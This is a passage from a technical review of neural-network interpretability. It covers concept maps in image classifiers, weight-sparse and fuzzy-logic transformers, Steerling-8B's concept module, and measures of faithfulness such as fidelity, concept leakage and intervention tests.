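A sub-network shows which filters matter for a class, but naming what they detect would take a second method. In two networks with skip connections, Hu and colleagues found that the filters that best identified a class were in the 15th or 16th layer, not the last, so the most specific concepts don't always belong at the end.

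### Maps of concepts across layers

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) comes closer to describing the whole network. For a given layer, the method divides images of one class into regions according to the network's activations and groups similar regions from different images. Each group becomes a concept in that layer. To measure the link between concepts in two layers, the method finds the direction of the earlier concept and calculates how far a small step in that direction would move the deeper layer's activations towards the later concept.

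They applied this to all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 for the class "tow truck". In the second layer, a green and brown stripe pattern builds on simpler stripes and the colour brown. In the ninth, "wheel on the road" builds on wheels and asphalt from the eighth. In the last layer, both the trucks and their surroundings strongly influence the label. In tests, classes with stronger paths through the map tended to receive higher scores.

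The map looks much like the nested formula, but its arrows have weights instead of logical connectives. Strong links from wheels and asphalt to "wheel on the road" don't show whether the network requires both or accepts either, so reading them as "and" goes beyond what the method measured. The method produces only groups, and people name them after looking at a few example regions.

### How separation changes with depth

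Measurements in *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) suggest that whether concepts become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers depends on the kind of network, so a designer may not be able to rely on depth as a guide. For each concept in each layer, the paper fits a cone around the average direction of 50 examples, limited to the range of lengths that the examples have. It then tests this region on equal numbers of new inputs with and without the concept. The disentanglement score is the share of inputs inside the region that have the concept, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation.

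For 1,000 visual concepts, average scores ranged from 0.503 to 0.551 across models and components. The image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, scored 0.504, which means a typical region also contained about 93% of the images without the concept. Groups of related words in a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.786.

The scores rose sharply towards the final layers in several image encoders, but in the language model they generally fell in later layers, most of all for the groups of words. Other studies had also found that information about individual words is clearest in the early layers.

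The low scores for images don't prove that the networks mix up their concepts. The farthest of the 50 examples determines the width of the cone, so one unusual photograph can make the region much too large. Each activation vector also describes a whole image, and a photograph of a bed usually contains other things. The method measures how much regions overlap, not whether any unit carries a single concept, and a classifier might still separate two concepts whose regions overlap almost completely. The change in scores with depth is more informative because the same test applies to every layer. It suggests that a rule such as "specific concepts in deep layers", which suits image classifiers, could assign many of a language model's concepts to the wrong layers.

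## Language models built to be readable inside

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each number is a channel, and every layer adds to the stream. Attention heads copy information from one token to another. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time and have hidden units like those of an image classifier. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

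Nobody has a list of concepts for every layer of a language model. Researchers have therefore constrained other things during training, such as how many connections a unit has, which function it computes, or what makes up the input to the last step.

### Most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and limited their connections by keeping most weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then fewer and fewer over the first half of training. The limit applies in every layer and to the numbers that represent each token. A table of which tokens tend to follow which stays dense, so that the sparse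 weights don't have to store this information.

A unit with only a few connections can't combine information from hundreds of channels. Training therefore favors keeping each concept in one place, although no one specifies which concepts the network should use.

To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two tokens, and pruned the model to find a circuit for each task. Each node has a learned switch that turns it on or off. A node is a feed-forward unit, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

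At any given loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts Python about equally well. The model could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was turned off, but its performance dropped severely when only the circuit was turned off.

The 16-fold figure may partly reflect how Gao and colleagues measure size, which is mainly by counting connections. Ten units that read from ten channels have 100 connections in a dense model but perhaps 20 in a sparse one. Counting nodes would be a stricter comparison.

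### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must also close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The sparse model handles this in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark. A second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string. A positive value favours the double mark, and a negative value the single one.

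The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two feed-forward units and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, so a reader could also inspect the 32 that this task doesn't use. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

The circuit for closing lists is harder to write as a formula because it relies on graded values. It has to output two closing brackets if one list is inside another. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages this channel over all tokens so far. A second head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than a single bracket gives over 10. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues found that it did, even without pruning, and that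 dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This correct prediction about the complete model is better evidence for the explanation than a low loss in the pruned model.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third.

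But Drori's pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing correctly between "he" and "she". A search through thousands of nodes can evidently find a combination that gives almost any desired answer when the rest of the model is turned off.

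Pruned circuits can also behave differently from the model on new inputs. In one task, the model completes a sentence about two people with "him" or "her", which should match the gender of the first person mentioned. The sentences used for pruning always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. This shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. The complete model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in such sentences, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that gave it a probability close to zero.

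Drori set the activations of removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. The results are evidence against the pruning method but don't show that sparse training itself fails. They also matter less for the list circuit, because the error predicted from it appeared in the complete model.

Dense models may be easier to read than their number of connections suggests. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that most contributions to a logit cancel out, so counting their absolute sizes makes a prediction look far more complicated than it is. In a 12-layer dense model, eight feed-forward units and attention channels were enough to produce the same token with all the others at that position set to zero. Oskin's count of eight isn't comparable to the size of a circuit from Gao and colleagues, because the eight components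 explain one prediction and rely on intact computation at all earlier tokens, while the circuit covers a whole task and all positions. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary feed-forward units describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do.

### The price of sparse weights, and bridges to dense models

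Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights gives it smaller circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better. Gao and colleagues have not yet kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers don't expect such models to match the best dense ones. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train a new model a downside that the researchers accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

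They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention and feed-forward layer. When a computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, training rewards it for giving the same predictions as the dense model.

In one test with four-layer models, the input contained a string in double quotation marks. The researchers changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single quotation mark, then translated this change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently has a direction that represents the type of quotation mark, but the test doesn't show that the dense model computes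 this direction through the same connections as the sparse model.

### What a single weight does

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do different things in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text.

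They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of these places, each as a small program that outputs true or false for every token. Two numbers measure how good a description is:

- *Recovery* is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is active only where the description is true.
- *Inverse* is the share that disappears when the weight is active only where the description is false.

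Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight active only where its description is true reduces that rise to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it active only everywhere else reduces the rise to 0.0008, inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, here 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best description scores at least 0.75 and is true of no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes descriptions that are always true, which would get a perfect score.

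The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The stricter test uses ten new pieces of text and requires the average score to clear the bar reliably:

| Model | Same text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the gap is much wider on new text. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models have no reliable description. Even among the weights whose removal does the most damage, only about a quarter passed. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%, which doesn't match the rates in the table. The rates also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, although the order of the four models stays the same.

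Most of the successful descriptions only check whether the current token is on a short list. For example, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from". A unit that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. None of the descriptions tracks anything over a longer stretch of text, such as whether a string is still open, so the method could miss weights that have a clear function of that kind. The method also shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

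### Units that compute fuzzy logic

Another approach changes what each unit computes. In Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, two sigmoid functions turn the residual stream into two values A and B between 0 and 1. The layer then outputs

A AND B = A × B  and  A AND NOT B = A × (1 − B).

The layer uses the product version of fuzzy logic and has as many weights as the one it replaces. Some units also check whether a property has occurred earlier in the text, or how often. These units work like a soft version of the quantifier "there exists", which the propositional formulas from concept networks lack.

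*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) extends the idea to attention. An attention head computes where to look and what to copy, and the new design applies the same AND and AND NOT operations to what it copies. It leaves the output weights unconstrained. An earlier design required each head's output to correspond to tokens, which seems more readable, but the heads learned to output a constant that reflected how common each token is, whatever the text was about.

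The constraint covers all 12 layers of a model with 125 million parameters, but only part of each. Every attention head uses the new units, while a quarter or half of the feed-forward units do and the rest remain ordinary. An extra training objective, v(1 − v), pushes each value v towards 0 or 1. These are the results of the most readable versions on two tests, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and BLiMP (recognising grammatical sentences), in per cent:

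| | LAMBADA, one pass through the data | BLiMP, one pass | LAMBADA, two passes | BLiMP, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 25.4 | 80.7 | 27.5 | 82.3 |
| A quarter logical units | 24.7 | 80.6 | 26.4 | 80.9 |
| Half logical units | 26.1 | 79.8 | 26.2 | 79.3 |

Oskin describes this as parity, because each figure comes from a single training run. This is reasonable for LAMBADA, where five successful runs of a similar ordinary model in *Through the Looking Glass* ranged from 24.8% to 27.4%. But after two passes the ordinary model is ahead on both tests, and its perplexity on LAMBADA, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the correct word, is 78.1 compared with 94.6 and 98.2. The earlier paper on feed-forward layers also found a gap in grammar that widened in the second pass, and adding units only halved that gap. A modest loss of performance therefore seems more likely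 than none.

The units are also less logical than their definition suggests. When a quarter of the units were logical, only 25% of the A and B values in the feed-forward layers both varied with the text and were usually close to 0 or 1. Another 70% barely varied. If B is always close to 1, A AND B is just A, so the unit has the form of a logical operation but doesn't combine anything.

Oskin uses the text "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst", to illustrate what a reader can learn. The units that contribute most include one that promotes superlatives and one that promotes words such as "not", "instead" and "less". This combination makes sense, but the logical form adds little to the explanation. The superlative unit computes A AND NOT B, where both A and B respond to determiners such as "the", and it isn't obvious why this should yield a superlative.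 The ordinary model also has a superlative unit that contributes to "worst".

### When a readability score rewards dead units

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, explains why so many values become constant. Averaged over many tokens, the objective v(1 − v) equals

μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the unit's mean. A unit that is 1 for half the tokens and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A unit that is always 0 also has a penalty of zero. The objective can't tell a perfect detector from a dead unit, and the dead one is easier to reach. The remedy is a second objective that requires each value to vary by a minimum amount.

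When training directly encouraged values to vary and stay close to 0 or 1, 78% of the feed-forward values and 50% of the attention values did both. This is a large improvement, but the percentages measure the same properties that training targeted. Only about half of the feed-forward units produced an output that matched a recognisable category of words. Abstract concepts also remained spread over many units, so the logical units hadn't eliminated superposition.

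A further penalty on units that are active at the same time moved one concept from 562 units to one. The result comes close to a disentangled layer, but the penalty enforces statistical independence, which doesn't suit concepts that occur together, such as beds and lamps. Oskin reports no loss of quality but hasn't measured how well the model handles unfamiliar combinations of concepts, where a loss would be most likely.

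Failed training can also make a model look readable. In *Through the Looking Glass*, three of eight ordinary models trained badly, and their weights were a better guide to which inputs drive each unit than the weights of the five good models. A high readability score is therefore informative only if the model also predicts text well.

### One concept stage at the end

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, has named concepts but places them after the last transformer layer. It learned to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from 2026 that is the source of all the figures here, a concept module splits the final hidden state h into three parts:

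h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from over 33,000 known concepts. The module multiplies each concept's learned embedding by the concept's strength in the current text. It computes the second part, u, in the same way from a much larger set of concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder of h is ε.

The last step of the model is linear, so every logit is the sum of contributions from known concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder. Suppose the text is "Alice likes ice" and the logit of "cream" is 5. The known concept "dessert" might contribute 2.5, other known concepts 0.5, discovered concepts 1.2 and the remainder 0.8. If a user sets the contribution of "dessert" to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the logit falls to 2.5.

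This split is exact, as Guide Labs emphasises, because the remainder is defined as h − k − u. The parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random. The universal matching property of AND-OR interactions holds for a similar reason. The concepts matter only to the extent that the remainder is small, which training encourages by dropping the remainder at random.

The known concepts need labeled text, so Guide Labs used language models to collect concepts from millions of documents and trained a smaller model to label over a trillion tokens. Each label applies to a whole passage, typically about 150 tokens on web pages, rather than to the specific words that express the concept. In a small study, people rated how well a concept's name fitted its characteristic words. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people scored 3.50. This suggests that the automatic names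 describe the word lists well, but the study didn't test whether the concept strengths inside Steerling-8B match those names.

The company mainly claims that such models become more readable as they grow. It trained models with and without the concept module across three orders of magnitude of computing and reports that the module reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concept labels more accurately, separated known from discovered concepts more clearly, relied less on the remainder, and had embeddings that matched the concept names better. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of comparable open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

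Guide Labs describes these trends as better disentanglement, but the measures don't test whether all information about a concept passes through that concept alone. Accuracy here means agreement with the automatic labels, and a language model judged how well the embeddings matched the names. A smaller remainder could also mean that the discovered concepts, which aren't named in advance, contribute more.

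### Do the labelled concepts cause the output?

In one sense they do, because changing a concept's strength changes the logits by a known amount. But the module computes these strengths from h, after the transformer layers have run. Those layers may already have encoded "cream" as the next word because it often follows "ice", and the module could then detect "dessert" in the result. The concept would still contribute 2.5 to the logit, although the layers had not used it to predict the word.

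The known concepts can also leak, meaning that they carry information about other concepts. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The calculation would still correctly predict the effect of removing "sports", but a reader would mistakenly attribute all of that effect to sports. The company therefore limits its claim to specified questions about the output and says the claim does not cover every unit or attention head.

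### Compared with disentangling every layer

The sleeping-area unit from the room classifier, bed ∧ (lamp ∨ nightstand), shows how these constraints differ from the original proposal. Sparse weights would give the unit only a few inputs, but any of them could mix several concepts. Gao and colleagues found that concepts were still spread over several nodes in their more complex circuits. A fuzzy-logic unit would perform a known operation, but in Oskin's model each of its two operands is a weighted sum of all 768 channels, so "A AND NOT B" can be as hard to put into words as an ordinary unit. A concept stage like Steerling-8B's could output "bedroom" at the end without showing that the model had detected a bed.

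Sparse weights and fuzzy logic could in principle be combined, since sparse weights limit how many inputs a unit has and fuzzy logic limits the operation it performs on them. A unit with three inputs and a known operation could be written as a short rule. Someone would still have to find out what the inputs represent, and the single-weight study suggests that this is difficult even in a model with very few connections.

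## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Suppose a method explains the room classifier with the rule bed ∧ ¬stove. Four questions decide whether the rule is faithful, and each needs its own measure:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the formula agree with the network's outputs? | Fidelity on ordinary test inputs |
| Does it still agree on unusual inputs? | Fidelity on inputs unlike those that produced the formula |
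| Do the concept units mean what their names say? | Concept accuracy on inputs from the task itself, tests of the names on new images, and leakage scores |
| Does changing a concept change the output as the formula predicts? | Interventions: how often the formula and the network respond in the same way |

An explanation can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a rule labels a unit "stove" when the unit detects tiles. The rule can match every output of the network and correctly predict the effects of interventions, but it fails the third test because the label is wrong. The two published rules for even digits agree on ordinary images but disagree on a smudged one, so at most one of them can match a given network on that image.

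Interventions can expose errors that a fidelity score doesn't. Suppose every bedroom in the test set has a bed and a lamp, and no other room has either. If the network identifies bedrooms only by the bed, the rules "bedroom if bed" and "bedroom if lamp" both have 100% fidelity. But setting the lamp value to false for a bedroom doesn't change the network's output, although under the second rule it should.

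Accurate concept units don't guarantee high fidelity. Even if the bed and stove units are right for every photograph, the network may also use a hospital sign in the background. No formula over the two concepts can then match all its outputs.

### Unusual inputs

Fidelity figures such as those for the entropy network come from test data that resemble the training data. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that also contains unfamiliar inputs. It consists of generated pictures of two kinds of fictional robot, and a known rule sets the probability of each kind based on the robot's body parts. The rule depends partly on whether the feet are pointy or flat. The feet come in ten shapes, but the training pictures show only six, and the concept list names these six shapes instead of "pointy" and "flat".

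In the test set, 40% of the robots have an unfamiliar foot shape. All six foot concepts are false for them, so a formula over the concepts can't distinguish pointy feet from flat ones. A standard concept bottleneck model has the same problem. Even with every concept value corrected by hand, it classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. With "pointy feet" as a single concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

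A concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of one value, behaves less predictably. Skirzyński and colleagues trained it four times and measured how much its label score differed, on average, between pointy and flat feet. The difference was between 7.6 and 13.3 for familiar shapes, but 7.7, 1.6, 0.1 and 0.9 in the four networks for unfamiliar ones. A formula that ignores unfamiliar feet would describe the third network well and the first one badly, and measuring fidelity only on familiar robots would not reveal the poor fit.

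### Concept names that don't transfer

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model leaves a trained network unchanged, adds a concept layer on top of its hidden units, and trains a new label predictor on the concept values. The concept labels come from another dataset or from a vision-language model, and either source can give a unit the wrong meaning.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on generated pictures of objects with a known shape, colour and texture. They compared the trained label predictor with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. The results are in per cent:

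| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, trained predictor | Label accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Visually different pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task pictures, 25% random label errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

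The trained predictor reaches at least 99% in every row because it learns to work with whatever the units contain. The fixed rule can't adapt, so it exposes errors in the units. In the last row, even the concept accuracy of 85% is misleading. Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects in images, could barely detect the concepts, and a unit that always outputs "absent" is right most of the time if the concept is rare.

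Schmalwasser and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random directions in the latent space. On a dataset of everyday photographs, accuracy approached that of the original network as the number of directions grew. Real concept sets did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

A label predictor can be accurate even when its input concepts are meaningless, so label accuracy is almost no evidence that the concepts are named correctly. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" have the values 3a + b and a − 2b. If these values are 5 and −3, then a must be 1 and b must be 2. The predictor can therefore recover the original activations and compute the label as the original network would.

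The third row of the table shows that wrong labels aren't always harmful. Random errors tend to cancel out during training, but systematic ones don't. If a labelling model marks a stove wherever it finds tiles, for example, the stove unit learns to detect tiles. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for a linear concept layer, label errors do no harm if they are uncorrelated with the network's activations. They suggest ranking labelling models by this correlation, with the lowest first. Grounding DINO ranked first, with a correlation of 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP, although its concepts did far worse with the fixed rule. The correlation is evidently a poor guide unless one also considers how large the errors are.

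The other measure looks more useful. It is how easily a classifier can learn to distinguish the concept examples from the task's images, using only the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds easily, the concepts probably won't transfer. This measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the loss in concept accuracy on the generated pictures, and it needs no concept labels for the task.

### Testing a name on generated images

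A researcher can test a proposed name for a unit on new pictures. In *CoSy* (2024), Kopf, Bommer and colleagues use a text-to-image model to generate pictures of the named concept, then compare the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs.

Suppose a unit named "stove" has activations of 0.5 and 0.9 on two generated pictures, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on three control photographs. The first score is the AUC, which is 0.83 here because the generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs. The second score is the difference between the two means, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations:

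(0.70 − 0.33) / 0.25 ≈ 1.5

The AUC shows how reliably the unit separates the two sets, and the second score shows by how much.

Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output units, whose correct names are known. In ResNet18, correct names had an average AUC of 0.98, while random names had 0.47, which is close to chance. The second score was 6.46 for correct names and −0.11 for random ones. The naming methods they compared were generally less accurate for units in lower layers than for those in higher layers.

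The check covers output units, which are the easiest case because training pushes each one towards exactly one class. In a hidden layer, the check could miss two kinds of error. First, a generated image of a stove will probably also show a kitchen, so a unit that detects tiles could pass as a stove unit. Second, a polysemantic unit that responds to both stoves and temples can pass, because the generated stoves will activate it more than most control photographs do. Its score will be high even though "stove" describes only half of what it detects.

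### How concept values leak

A unit can have the right name and still carry extra information. Suppose a classifier distinguishes bedrooms from hospital wards, and its concept encoder gives "bed" a value of 0.9 in bedrooms and 0.6 in wards. A Boolean rule treats both values as true because they are above 0.5, but the label predictor receives the exact numbers and can use them to tell the rooms apart. An explanation based only on whether "bed" is true would omit the difference in values that led to the answer.

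Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced two scores for this. *Concept-task leakage* measures how much more a concept value reveals about the label than the true concept does:

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept value, c is the true value, and y is the label. I is the mutual information between two quantities, and H is the entropy of the label, the amount of information needed to determine it.

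With 50 bedrooms and 50 wards that all contain a bed, the true concept is always "true" and provides no information about the room type. The encoder's value identifies the room type completely, so it provides one bit. The entropy of the label is also one bit, so the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A rule that rounds the value gives the same answer for all 100 rooms, so it agrees with the network on only 50.

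*Inter-concept leakage* measures how much more two concept values reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

ICL = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

Suppose every room also has a lamp, and the encoder gives "lamp" 0.8 in bedrooms and 0.7 in wards. The lamp value then determines the bed value, although the true concepts share no information because they never vary. This score is also 1. Like the impurity score for whitened layers, it doesn't count natural links between concepts.

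Skirzyński and colleagues report both scores, averaged over concepts or pairs of concepts, for one training run of each model on the robot pictures:

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck model | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

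Concept embeddings leaked almost twice as much as the standard model on both scores. This is unsurprising, since Parisini and colleagues describe concept-task leakage as part of the embeddings' design. They also found inter-concept leakage, which the design doesn't require.

The energy-based model has a leakage score near zero for a different reason. It predicts the label directly from an encoding of the image and lists the concepts alongside. In an extreme version, a black box would output "bedroom" from the pixels while a separate network correctly reported a bed and no stove. The reported concepts would leak nothing because the label predictor never uses them, but for the same reason they would not explain the label. A low leakage score is therefore good evidence of a faithful explanation only if the label depends on the concepts.

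Leakage and wrong names are separate faults. In experiments by Schmalwasser and colleagues, the model trained on the task's own pictures made no concept errors but had the highest leakage of four versions, 0.56 on another published leakage score. The version trained on visually different pictures made many concept errors but had less leakage, at 0.41. The researchers also describe the opposite case, wrong concepts with no leakage, but this example is weaker because it uses the fixed rule, for which the leakage score is zero by definition.

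### Changing a concept value

The most direct intervention test would set concept values by hand and count how often the network responds as the formula predicts. Published tests usually supply the true concept values instead and measure how much label accuracy improves. This improvement is useful to know, but it depends both on how wrong the original values were and on how the label predictor uses them.

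Skirzyński and colleagues separate the two by also giving each model its own concept values, rounded to true or false. If the label depended only on the true-or-false values, this would change nothing. They trained the models once with correct concept labels and once with labels for the same concepts from CLIP. The table shows the change in label accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots on which they intervened:

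| Model | Correct labels: own values | Correct labels: true values | CLIP labels: own values | CLIP labels: true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0 | +27.7 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concept embedding | −18.0 | +9.3 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Probabilistic | −17.7 | −6.7 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| Energy-based | −6.0 | +3.5 | −44.5 | −43.2 |

With correct labels, the standard model lost nothing when it received its own rounded values, so its label predictor didn't depend on the leaked information that the earlier score detected. The energy-based model had almost no measured leakage but still lost 6 points, because an intervention makes it predict from the concepts instead of the image. This test catches a bypass that the leakage scores miss, but it doesn't measure only leakage, because rounding can also discard real doubt. For example, a bed value of 0.55 can reflect real doubt about whether there is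 a bed.

With labels from CLIP, every model lost accuracy even when it received the true values. The loss was about as large when it received its own values, so most of the loss must come from overwriting the graded numbers. A person who corrects a mistaken concept in such a model is more likely to lower its accuracy than to raise it.

The result also depends on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. For the standard model, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model did no better than chance at judging whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. So a small improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the network ignores its concepts.

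Setting a unit's value by hand tests only the label predictor. To test the concept encoder too, a researcher has to edit the input, for example by painting over the stove in the photograph but leaving the tiles. If the stove unit stays on, it is misnamed, and changing its value by hand could not have shown this.

Ablation switches a unit off by replacing its value, and the choice of replacement can affect the result, as it may have in the dispute over pruned circuits in language models. Zero, for example, may be a value that the unit never takes on real inputs. Ablation also doesn't remove any copies of the unit's information held elsewhere in the network. If the lamp unit's value also encodes the bed, the network may still answer "bedroom" with the bed unit off. The network then uses information about the bed, but a formula that ties this information to the bed unit alone is wrong.

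### Training against leakage

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) add a leakage penalty to the training objective of a model for images and text. The penalty is the square of the difference in the formula for concept-task leakage, without the cut-off at zero, so it also penalizes concept values that carry less information about the label than the true concept does. They estimate the mutual information with smooth curves instead of counting values in bins, so that the penalty has a usable gradient for training.

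On news articles from four sections, the penalty lowered concept-task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the penalty doesn't target it. For example, early in training, the values of the concept "athletic performance" differed between food, music and technology articles, where it should hardly matter. Later, the three groups of values had almost merged.

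Moreau and colleagues also replaced the linear label predictor with one that learns a curve for each concept and class. A predictor that is too simple can cause the encoder to store extra information in the concept values. The change reduced average leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error.

The lower score alone is weak evidence, because training targeted almost exactly the quantity that the score measures. The intervention test is more convincing. On the news articles, the researchers' model was the only one of four whose accuracy kept improving as they replaced more concept values with the reference values. A model that uses an extra connection only during training became less accurate.

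Two details weaken the result. Moreau and colleagues claim the lowest leakage of the models they compared, but on the bird photographs with the larger of two base networks, independent training leaked less (0.025 against 0.045), though it was also 13 points less accurate. The "true" concept values for the news articles are similarity scores from other neural networks. If those networks wrongly rate food articles as more athletic than technology articles, the leakage score treats the error as part of the concept.

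### The case for leakage

According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), leakage about the label can be useful if it is well controlled and the list of concepts is incomplete, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) goes further in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, arguing that accurate models often need leakage. Real concept lists are rarely complete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list can't use anything else in the image.

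The argument depends on where the extra information is stored. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the extra information covers what the listed concepts miss about the label, and if each concept has its own component, which an intervention can change without destroying the rest. In the hospital example, storing the type of room in the bed value fails the second condition, because setting the value to 1 erases the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. A separate, unnamed unit that responds to medical equipment could satisfy both conditions.

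To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training objective that minimises the label error when every concept has its true value. The main experiment uses bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One model has 22 concept units and 500 unnamed ones, and the other is an independently trained bottleneck model with the 22 concepts alone:

| | With 500 unnamed units | Concepts only |
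|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The leaky model was much more accurate, detected the concepts about equally well and benefited more from corrections. The two models also gave their largest weights to similar concepts. They shared an average of 4.31 of the five highest-weighted units per species, compared with 4.45 for two training runs of the concepts-only model. Without the additional objective, the overlap was 2.01.

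This is good evidence that leakage doesn't always prevent useful interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky models stop responding to interventions when the concept list is incomplete. The robot benchmark gives the defence mixed support. Before any correction, the concept embedding model was right for 85.8% of the robots and the standard model for 77.6%, although an important concept was missing from the list. But the concept embedding model lost 18 points when it received its own rounded values, which suggests that an intervention removes more than it should, even though the model's training included random interventions.

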